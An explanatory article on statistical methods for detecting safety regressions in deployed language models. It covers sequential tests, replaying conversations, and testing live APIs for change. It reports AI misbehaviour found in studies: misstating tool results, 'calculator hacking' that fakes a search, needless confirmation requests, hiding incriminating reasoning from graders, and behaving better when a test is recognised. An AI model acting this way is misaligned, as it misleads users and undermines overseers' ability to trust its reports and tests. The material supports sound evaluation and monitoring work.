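The test raises an alarm after the fifth batch. If the first two batches had contained no harmful answers, the score would have fallen to 0.14 and the test would have ended without an alarm.

If the rate is still 1, the next batch leaves the score unchanged on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. If more than 1 in 20 such gamblers reached £20 and stopped, their average would exceed £1, and the game would not be fair. So a provider that drops the lower limit and raises an alarm only when the score reaches 20 can check after every conversation, indefinitely, with at most a 5 per cent chance of ever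 raising a false alarm. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

This test is slow to raise an alarm when a system runs well for a long time and then deteriorates. After ten batches with one harmful answer each, the score is down to about 0.05, so it has to rise much further to reach the alarm level. The CUSUM method (short for "cumulative sum") solves this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls lower. With these resets, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the provider controls the average time between false alarms instead. With an alarm level of 20 and a check after each batch, that average is at least 20 batches.

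These guarantees hold only if the assumed starting rate is correct. If the old rate was really 1.3 per 100,000 rather than 1, the limit on the chance of ever reaching 20 rises from 5 to about 41 per cent, even though the rate has not changed since.

### Sequential monitoring of deployed models

Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed an early method that doesn't require an exact starting error rate. The analyst calculates an upper limit for the old error rate from a labelled sample, then keeps updating a lower limit for the current rate that stays valid however often it is checked. An alarm sounds when the lower limit for the current rate exceeds the upper limit for the old one by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. The tolerance keeps harmless changes from setting off alarms. When the researchers altered images of handwritten digits in several ways, only shifting the digits to one side consistently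 set off the alarm, because only that alteration consistently and seriously reduced the model's accuracy.

For rare harms, the method needs much larger samples than the simulations used. With 1,000 labelled examples, the simulated margin of error on the old rate was about 2.5 percentage points, which is 2,500 times a rate of 1 in 100,000.

The method also needs correct labels, which usually means paying people to provide them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, used an AI model to label most of the data and a few human labels to correct its errors. In a question-answering test with one human label and 15 automatic ones per step, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using human labels alone, so the automatic labels cut the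 delay from about 250 steps to about 220. The expected delay is shorter for larger rises, according to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023).

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested monitors for safety classifiers, the models that score text for harm and often serve as filters. Each of 800 runs began with 500 harmless prompts, then switched to 300 from a different source, most of them harmful. The monitor compared the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores with that of the first scores in the run. Leong set the alarm level using 50 runs without a switch.

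Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the switch and a parallel run without a switch raised no alarm. By that standard, the monitor detected the switch in 86.8 per cent of runs. With the 100-score window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. False-alarm rates ranged from 2.0 to 9.5 per cent, depending on the classifier. Every run eventually produced an alarm, so in each failure either the alarm came before the switch or the parallel run raised one too.

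These delays are short because nearly all the traffic changed at once. When only 12 per cent of prompts changed in a simulation, the same kind of monitor caught the change in 55 per cent of runs, after an average of 1,421 prompts, while CUSUM caught it in every run, after an average of 88. On a realistic mixture of harmless traffic, including creative writing and code, the first monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 per cent, but recalibrating it on that mixture brought the rate down to 2.6 per cent. CUSUM's false-alarm rate was near 100 per cent in one run of the mixed-traffic experiment and barely increased in another, so its advantage in practice is uncertain.

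Leong's monitor detects a change in classifier scores, not a loss of accuracy. Since the change in these runs was in the prompts, an alarm would be a reason to check whether the users have changed before blaming the system.

### Clusters and grader errors

The calculations so far treat harmful answers as independent, but one distressed user may have several harmful conversations in a week. In the earlier example, with an average of four independent reports a month, about one month in 20 had eight or more. If the reports come in pairs, because each affected person sends two, about one month in seven does. If they come in fours, about one month in four does.

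If every affected user contributes four harmful conversations, detecting a doubling takes four times as much data as it would if each contributed one. The analyst should therefore count affected users as well as conversations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* treats six paraphrases of a test question as one unit for the same reason.

News stories are harder to handle, because one widely reported death can change what thousands of people discuss in the same week. The analyst needs data from more weeks, or a comparison group that followed the same news. Counting users or grading more conversations from that week doesn't fix the problem.

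Grader errors can also hide a real rise. Suppose the grader catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000. When the true rate doubles from 1 to 2 per 100,000, the flag rate rises only from 11 to 12 per 100,000, and detecting that rise takes about 18 million conversations per period. If people check the flags and discard the false ones, 2.35 million conversations per period are enough again, and the checkers read only about 540 flags across both periods. Checking flags can't recover harmful answers that the grader missed.

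The grader may also change during monitoring. Li extends the earlier check, running a new grader on old conversations, by having the grader regularly re-mark a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. With 200 answers, this method detected a real change of grader version in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 answers, re-marked less often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

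### "No change found" and "no change larger than X"

Suppose a provider finds three harmful answers in 300,000 conversations before an update and three in 300,000 after it. The provider can truthfully report that it found no change, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of changes reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of almost 90 per cent to a more than sevenfold rise.

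With 300 harmful answers in each period, the provider could rule out a rise of more than about 17 per cent at the usual level of confidence. If 1 in 100,000 conversations produced a harmful answer, that would take 30 million conversations per period. Evaluators can also calculate such bounds for repeated tests of language models, and should decide beforehand how large a change would matter.

### Choosing the alarm level

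The usual 5 per cent level is a convention. A provider can instead set the alarm level by weighing the harm of missing a real deterioration against the harm of rolling back a good update. Li notes that mistakes in both directions have serious consequences. A missed deterioration causes extra harm until someone discovers it by other means. At a million conversations a day, a rise from 1 to 2 per 100,000 means ten more harmful answers every day. A needless rollback removes the update's improvements, which may include safety fixes.

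Let q be the probability that the system got worse, M the harm from missing it and R the harm from a needless rollback. Rolling back is better when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × R, or equivalently when q is greater than R/(R + M). If a miss does ten times as much harm as a needless rollback, the provider should roll back once q exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the harms are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent.

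A provider can calculate q from the score in the worked example. Suppose 5 per cent of updates double the harm rate and the rest leave it unchanged, so the odds that an update is harmful start at 1 to 19. Multiplying these odds by the score brings them to 3.2 to 19 after the third batch, a probability of about 14 per cent. A provider that considers missing a harmful update ten times as bad as a needless rollback should roll back then, even though six in seven such rollbacks would be needless. A provider that considers the two errors equally bad should wait until the fifth batch, when the probability reaches 59 per cent.

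The inputs should be best estimates. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious figures, such as a 95 per cent upper limit, can backfire in calculations like this one. A provider that has seen no harm in 300,000 conversations and enters that upper limit, 1 in 100,000, as the expected rate will overstate the harm and may give up a useful update for little benefit. It should put its caution into the weight it gives to a miss, where others can see and dispute it.

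The formula also covers only one response, rollback. Less disruptive responses justify lower alarm levels, so the provider with equal costs might have people review more conversations when the score reaches 2 and roll back only when it reaches 19.

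## Giving the same conversations to two versions

When harm rises after an update, the users may have changed along with the system. To separate the two, an evaluator can replay recorded conversations with another version of the system and compare the new answers with the old ones. Both versions get the same inputs, so a change in users can't explain a difference in the answers. The decomposition in an earlier section estimates the new version's misbehaviour rate under the old usage mix, and replay measures it directly.

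A difference in the misbehaviour rate between the two versions can still come from chance or from the replay set-up, which may lack a tool, a filter or part of the system prompt that the live service has. Evaluators can measure both effects with a null test, in which they replay conversations to the same system that first answered them. Because the system is the same, any difference comes from chance or the set-up.

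An unchanged model can, by chance, answer many prompts differently the second time. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, had two unchanged open models answer 2,000 chat prompts twice, varying only how many prompts the computer processed at once. An AI judge found that the substance of the answer differed for 21 per cent of prompts with one model and 11 per cent with the other. An evaluator who looked only for changed answers would therefore find many even if the model had not been updated. It is better to grade both sets of answers for misbehaviour and compare the rates.

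### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues used replay to forecast how a new model would behave before OpenAI released it, a method they call deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer, in a set-up as close as possible to the live service.
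3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and use its rate on the replayed answers as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on live traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

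The researchers first checked whether replay could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests, which cover nine kinds of harmful content and consist of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In the 13 cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right 12 times (92 per cent) and the difficult prompts 7 times (54 per cent). Replay was right in every case that the difficult prompts got right, and in five more. Three of those five concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any of the difficult prompts, so they could not show a change. With small changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

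Forecast and live rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares rates by their ratios. Even a crude forecast can achieve a high correlation, because some misbehaviours are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's live rates would continue.

Before seeing the results, the researchers had registered the hypothesis that replay would beat this simple assumption of no change. The results did not support it. Replay came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, far from the usual threshold of 0.05). The scoring rule gave most weight to common misbehaviours, and replay would have had the better average score if a single kind, fabricated facts, had been left out. Replay came closer for 8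 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, assuming no change is bound to do badly on cases picked because they changed, and nobody knows before release which ones those will be.

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
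| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replaying conversations predicted the tripling of false statements about tools almost exactly, but it missed a rise of about 150 per cent in answers that encouraged emotional dependence. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. A forecast rise of less than 50 per cent is therefore weak evidence that harm will rise in live use.

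The preregistration also had weaknesses. The researchers filed forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the replay set-up. They first looked at the live results the next day, then found and corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison. In the corrected analysis, replay beat the difficult prompts at estimating rates (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't count this as confirmation because they had already seen the results.

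### Why some forecasts were far off

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's rate on replayed GPT-5.2 conversations, its rate on its own replayed conversations, and its live rate. The first two rates differ only in the conversations used, while the second and third differ only in the set-up, so comparing the second and third is a null test. Changing the conversations shifted rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most, and the larger errors came mainly from the set-up.

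The worst error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that their audit of replayed answers would have caught it before release. GPT-5.2's rate in live traffic was 11.0 cases per 100,000 answers. Replay forecast a fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the live rate rose to 35.2, about three times GPT-5.2's rate and 21 times the forecast. The researchers suspect that most such set-up errors arose because replay ran on different software from the live service, which they have since fixed.

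Evaluators can reduce this kind of error by replaying both versions in the same set-up and comparing the two replayed rates, because a fault that lowers both by the same proportion cancels out. On GPT-5.2's conversations, for example, the replayed rate of hateful content rose from 14.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4. Both figures were below the live rates, but the rise could not have come from a change in users. The comparison is still distorted if a fault affects only one version, such as when the new model relies on a tool that the replay lacks.

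Set-up problems are hardest to avoid with agents, which edit files, run programs and send requests over a network. Testers can't let an unreleased model act on real systems during a replay, because the model could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The files and web pages may also have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions between OpenAI employees and Codex, the company's programming agent.

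The researchers measured realism by showing an AI judge a real and a simulated session and asking which was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original transcript, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5 per cent, close to chance. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often in replayed sessions as in live ones. OpenAI reported that, in the same set-up, GPT-5.4's successor, GPT-5.5, misbehaved more often in most categories.

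By September 2026, OpenAI was using such simulations in its public safety reports. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the card also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. If the grader relied on that reasoning, some of the drop may have come from misbehaviour becoming harder to detect.

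### Why replay has an advantage over ordinary safety tests

Models can often tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classed 98.9 to 100 per cent of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of live conversations and 5.12 per cent of replayed ones. The obvious clues were exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py".

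A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this has already influenced alignment test results. If a new version recognises more tests than the old one, its scores can improve while its behaviour in real use stays the same or gets worse. According to the AI news outlet Transformer, the testing organisation Apollo Research concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low misbehaviour rates in its tests were weak evidence either way, because the model recognised the tests so often. Replayed conversations look like ordinary use, so a difference between two versions is less likely to arise because one is better at spotting tests.

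A model's ability to spot a test when asked is different from its tendency to think about being tested without a prompt. In tests designed to tempt models into scheming, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 26.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.018 per cent of live conversations and 0.007 per cent of replayed ones.

Invented tests can be made more realistic, but models may still recognise them as tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated coding sessions built from tasks that staff at the UK's AI Security Institute had given to Claude Code. Models could barely tell these from the real sessions, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. When the researchers used the same set-up to offer models a chance to sabotage safety research, the models could recognise the sessions as tests from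 the task itself. Replay avoids this problem by using tasks that people really set, but it can't show how a model would behave in a dangerous situation that users have not yet created.

Difficult-prompt tests can also favour the new version if the prompts were chosen because the old version failed on them. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 conversations in which the old version gave a harmful answer, and either version would answer each prompt harmfully 30 per cent of the time. The new version will give about 30 harmful answers, compared with the old version's recorded 100, so it will look much safer although nothing has changed. Running both versions again removes the effect of luck, but the prompts still target the old version's weak spots. OpenAI says older models do worse on its tests of known jailbreaks partly because the prompts were designed to defeat them. For a fair comparison, evaluators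 should choose conversations without regard to how either version answered.

### Replay by outsiders

Replay works best with private conversations, which only the provider has. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their chats.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations to each of three recent models. The resulting estimates of how often the models misbehaved differed from the rates in live use by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. The WildChat estimates were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, when guessing would be right in 50 per cent. An outsider with WildChat could therefore notice a large deterioration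 but not reliably detect a small one.

WildChat prompts can reveal model behaviours that did not exist when people wrote them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking on WildChat prompts about as often as in live use, although the prompts dated from 2023 and 2024. WildChat is much less useful for agents. Prediction errors were about 37 times larger on the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agent work than on the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted only of a greeting.

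Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for one category, answers that hide the model's uncertainty.

They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that appeared in both comparisons, the ranking was almost the same as one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The researchers suggest that both methods may mostly pick up ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, so the agreement doesn't prove that WildChat measures the more serious risks. The judge was an OpenAI model, which might have favoured answers from OpenAI's models. A second judge gave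 nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

To find out whether a system has changed since last month, an outsider needs access to last month's version as well as the current one. If the provider has withdrawn the old snapshot or changed its filters, only the provider can run the comparison. Even then, it must have kept the old weights, prompt, filters and settings.

### Testing an update on live traffic

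Providers can also compare versions in live use. In shadow running, the new version also answers current messages, but users see only the old version's answers. An A/B test is the kind of randomised trial described earlier. In a staged rollout, the provider gives the update to a few users and adds more if nothing goes wrong.

| Method | Who sees the new answers | Do both versions get the same inputs? | Does it show how users react? |
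|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nobody | Yes, from past conversations | No |
| Shadow running | Nobody | Yes, from current conversations | No |
| A/B test | A random group of users | Similar on average at the start | Yes |
| Staged rollout | A growing group of users | Only similar if the group is random | Yes |

Shadow running avoids the problem of old conversations, but the provider still has to stop the background version from acting on real systems. Otherwise, an agent might send the same email twice.

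A/B tests include live tools and users' reactions, which replay leaves out, but they expose people to a version that may be worse. They also detect only what the provider measures, and in 2025 an A/B test did not prevent the release of an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. If an A/B test shows deterioration but replay doesn't, the cause may be how users respond to the new version or something else the replay left out.

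Replay can also need less data. When both versions answer the same conversations, those in which both misbehave don't affect the difference between them. If p₁ and p₂ are the two misbehaviour rates and p₁₂ is the share of conversations in which both misbehave, the earlier sample-size formula becomes:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise in failures from 1 to 2 per 100,000 conversations takes 2.35 million conversations in each group of an A/B test. Replay takes 1.57 million if the new version repeats half of the old version's failures, and 785,000 if it repeats all of them and adds as many new ones.

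A staged rollout limits the harm while the provider collects data. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, its old misbehaviour rate is well established at 1 per 100,000, and an update doubles it. If the provider gives the update to a random 1 per cent of traffic, it needs about ten days to collect the million conversations that can reveal a doubling. In that time the update causes about 10 extra harmful answers, compared with 1,000 if everyone had received it.

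The first users need to resemble the later ones. OpenAI started GPT-6 Astra in a restricted internal deployment before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. That is a sensible way to look for dangerous actions by an agent, but watching programmers at an AI company use the model can't show how it will treat a distressed teenager.

### Certifying that an update changed only what it should

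An update usually has a purpose, such as improving medical answers, so a difference between versions isn't necessarily a fault. Usama and Qadir propose a way to check that an update changed behaviour only where the developer said it would. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update should affect and publishes a hash of the declaration, a digital fingerprint that would expose any later edit. The new version then runs in shadow, which means it receives the same inputs as the old one but its outputs aren't used. The evaluator measures what Usama and Qadir call leakage, the share of inputs outside the declared area on which the two versions make different decisions.

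Comparing the two versions' decisions requires no human labels, because nobody has to judge which decision is right. If an update changes nothing outside its intended area, an anytime-valid test needs 451 inputs to certify that leakage beyond that area is at most 2 per cent.

Usama and Qadir compared open models before and after ordinary updates, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and found that the updates changed answers well outside the subjects they targeted. Medical training changed 22.1 per cent of one model's medical answers and 9.9 per cent of its other answers. Accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 percentage points, so an average score would have hidden that 7.7 per cent of the answers there had switched between right and wrong. Another update taught the model to classify science and technology news as business. In the training questions, science and technology was option D and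 business was option C, and the model partly learned to prefer the letter C. More than 80 per cent of the answers it changed on unrelated questions moved to C.

Neither update qualified for even a 5 per cent certificate until the researchers added a training term that kept the model's choices on ordinary questions close to its old ones. Leakage then fell to between 1.4 and 3.3 per cent for the medical update and between 1.1 and 1.6 per cent for the news update, depending on how strongly they applied the term.

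The method doesn't yet work for open conversation, where chance alone changes the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of answers. Even for simple decisions, a 5 per cent limit allows 5,000 changes per 100,000 inputs, far too many to rule out a rise in harm from 1 to 2 per 100,000. An average can also hide damage in one area. An update that taught a model false facts changed only 5.3 per cent of answers outside its declared area, but about 90 per cent of answers on closely related subjects. Usama and Qadir warn against reading "certified" as "safe", since the certificate doesn't cover whether the intended changes are good.

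### What replay misses

Replay can't measure very rare failures without enormous samples. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and then correcting the estimate, but this works only if the evaluator knows roughly which conversations are riskier.

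The method also tests one answer at a time, and everything before that answer, including the old model's replies, stays the same. If a new model draws a lonely user into dependence over weeks, this might never be apparent from a single reply added to one of the old model's conversations. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts when they simulated several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

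People also adapt their prompts to a new version, which is why replaying old prompts missed about half of the improvement in the DALL-E experiment. Attackers adapt too, and they developed the recorded jailbreaks against older versions. A new version can therefore resist all of those jailbreaks and still have a weakness that someone finds in its first week.

New uses, such as a chatbot that can make payments, have no earlier conversations to replay. Evaluators may also be unable to use some conversations that do exist. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People may well choose temporary chats for the subjects they least want on record, such as suicidal thoughts, so evaluators who leave those chats out could miss a decline in safety where it would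 do the most harm.

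## Repeating the same tests on a live service

Outsiders such as customers, researchers and regulators can put a fixed set of questions to a live service, save the answers, and ask the same questions later. They can then compare the two sets of answers even if they no longer have access to the older version. As with replay, this rules out a change in users as the explanation for any difference, but not chance or a change in the grader or test set-up. Even a real change in the service may be unrelated to safety.

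### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of two models on the same questions. The models were GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable, and the older GPT-3.5. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6 per cent of 500 prime numbers in March but only 2.4 per cent in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

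Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100 per cent and one that always answered "no" would score zero. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) and tried the snapshots on 500 composite numbers, which have smaller divisors. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. In most cases the March version had listed the possible divisors without trying any of them. Neither version was checking whether the numbers were prime, and the update had mainly changed which answer GPT-4 guessed.

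Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model gains its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training. Developers then regularly use cheaper fine-tuning to change its behaviour, which can bring out or suppress a capability. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study showed changed behaviour but gave no evidence of lost capability.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The June version called nearly every number composite. It also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

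This looks more like a loss of ability, but the new composite numbers were easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which excluded any with a divisor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. A model that answered "prime" unless the last digit was even or a 5 would score about 84 per cent, the same as GPT-4 in March. GPT-4 may not have worked this way, but we can't tell from the overall score whether it used such a shortcut or really checked the numbers.

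A change in behaviour can still cause users as much trouble as a loss of ability. In March, 52 per cent of GPT-4's answers to a set of programming problems ran and passed the tests. In June only 10 per cent did, because the model had started adding formatting marks around its code. With those marks removed, 70 per cent of the June answers passed. The June version was better at programming, but software that ran its answers directly would have broken.

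GPT-4 improved on the study's safety questions. In March it directly answered 21 of 100 questions that it should have refused, and in June it answered 5. When the researchers added a popular jailbreak to the questions, it answered 78 in March and 31 in June. GPT-3.5 answered 2 of the plain questions in March and 8 in June, a rise small enough to be chance. Treating the prime-number result as a sign of general decline would have led to the wrong conclusion about GPT-4's safety.

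As a null test, the study also gave the same opinion survey twice to each version of GPT-3.5. Between the two runs, 2.8 per cent of answers differed for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version. Between March and June, 27 per cent of answers changed, so chance explains only a small part of the change.

### Detecting whether anything has changed

Testers can also check whether a service has changed at all, without judging which answers are good. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether the service draws its answers from the same distribution as a reference model, meaning that each possible answer is as likely from the service as from the reference. Testers can run their own copy of the reference model if its weights are public, but for a closed model they have to use answers they saved earlier.

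The tester puts the same prompts to both and measures how alike the answers are by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character. The distance between the two sets of answers is then:

distance = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose two old answers to the same prompt match at 30 positions on average, and two new answers also match at 30, but an old and a new answer match at only 22. The distance is 30 + 30 − (2 × 22) = 16. To find out whether chance could produce this, the tester shuffles the old and new answers together, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give a distance of 16 or more, the tester concludes that the service has changed.

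In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent to detect changes that included hidden watermarks and quantisation, in which a provider stores the weights less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 did.

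*DiFR* (2025) describes a related test that compares a single answer from the service with about 100 from the tester's own copy. The test needs the probabilities that the copy assigns to each word, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

A dollar per audit is cheap for an occasional check, but hourly checks would cost thousands of dollars a year. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by choosing prompts that are unusually sensitive to change. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and scores every candidate for the next one. At temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness, it picks the candidate with the highest score. For most prompts the first token is therefore always the same, and a slight change to the model won't alter it. For a few prompts, however, two candidates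 are almost tied. Small variations in the server's arithmetic then make the first token switch between them, and even a slight change to the model can break the tie. The method has three steps:

1. Send many short random prompts to the service three times each, and keep five whose first token varies.
2. Send each of the five another 50 times to record the usual mix of first tokens.
3. Later, send each of them three times and measure how far the mix has moved.

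The researchers tested the method on nine small open models that they had altered by known amounts. It gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Hourly checks at this level of accuracy would cost about $2.20 a year at the prices OpenAI charges for GPT-4.1. For the same money, the best rival method that also used only the service's answers did so 61 per cent of the time, and it needed $67 a year to reach 88 per cent.

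With only three answers per prompt, chance can easily mislead. If two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will give the same token a quarter of the time, even when nothing has changed. This would happen on all five prompts at once in about one of every 1,000 checks. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 live services daily for 23 days, or about 1,200 checks, so one such coincidence would be unsurprising. They counted a change only if the mix stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more.

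Eight services changed by this standard. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models. Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The researchers chose inexpensive services, so the results don't show how often the leading models change. The method also requires suitable prompts, and in a larger survey of 131 services, the researchers found at least one for 78 per cent.

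### Changed does not mean less safe

These tests detect differences of any kind. They would raise an alarm whether a provider trained its model to refuse more requests for help with crimes or fewer. GPT-4 would very likely have set off an alarm between March and June 2023, when its answers to dangerous questions were improving.

The size of the change is not a good guide to safety either. Gao and colleagues' distance measure explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in differences in programming accuracy. In some cases the distance was large because two models had failed in different ways, though their accuracy was equally poor. The connection could be weaker still for rare harms, since a change that affects one conversation in 100,000 would barely alter the answers to ordinary prompts.

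A service can become less safe without triggering an alarm. A short string of random text is unlikely to trigger a self-harm filter or the routing of distressed users to another model, so either could fail without the monitor detecting it. Prompts closer to the behaviour of concern would help. For example, *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of distance to the tools an agent picks, and a change in those choices may matter more than a change in wording. Deciding whether the new choices were worse would still require a separate judgement.

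Change detectors are therefore most useful for deciding when to run a more expensive safety test. A customer could check a service every hour for a few dollars a year, and run several hundred graded safety questions whenever the detector reported a change. The customer should also run those questions at regular intervals, in case a filter has failed without triggering the detector.

### Measuring a change in safety

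A graded safety test can show the direction of a change, but its score also varies by chance. The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan addresses this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026). Chemists check a laboratory scale by weighing the same object twice and then weighing objects of known mass. Kaplan checked a set of safety questions in a similar way, using two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not.

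The questions cover three subjects:

- Self-interest: whether the model declines resources or access that its task doesn't require (30 questions, each in six wordings).
- Oversight: whether it accepts being stopped or modified (30 questions, each in six wordings).
- Harmful requests: whether it refuses them (35 questions in one wording).

Another AI model decides whether each answer is acceptable. The measurement is the change in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points.

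In the null test, each version of a model answered every question twice, so the true difference between its two scores was zero. The two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval should miss the true difference about once in 20 times, and it did so for 2 of the 40 versions. The intervals therefore accounted for noise about correctly.

Kaplan then produced changes of known strength by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He compared each model with one fine-tuned only on correct advice, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct advice. If Kaplan had used the original model for comparison, he would have attributed that drop to the harmful advice.

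Both versions answer the same questions, so Kaplan can compare them question by question. He uses the variation between questions to calculate the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measured change. The smallest change the test would detect 80 per cent of the time is 2.8 standard errors, the same multiple as in the earlier sample-size formula. Detecting a change half that size equally reliably takes four times as many questions.

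For self-interest, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. For harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points because there were only 35 questions. A test of that size would often miss a fall in refusals from 87 to 77 per cent. A better grader would hardly help, since grading accounted for only 2 to 16 per cent of the noise on self-interest. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness, which asking more questions would average out.

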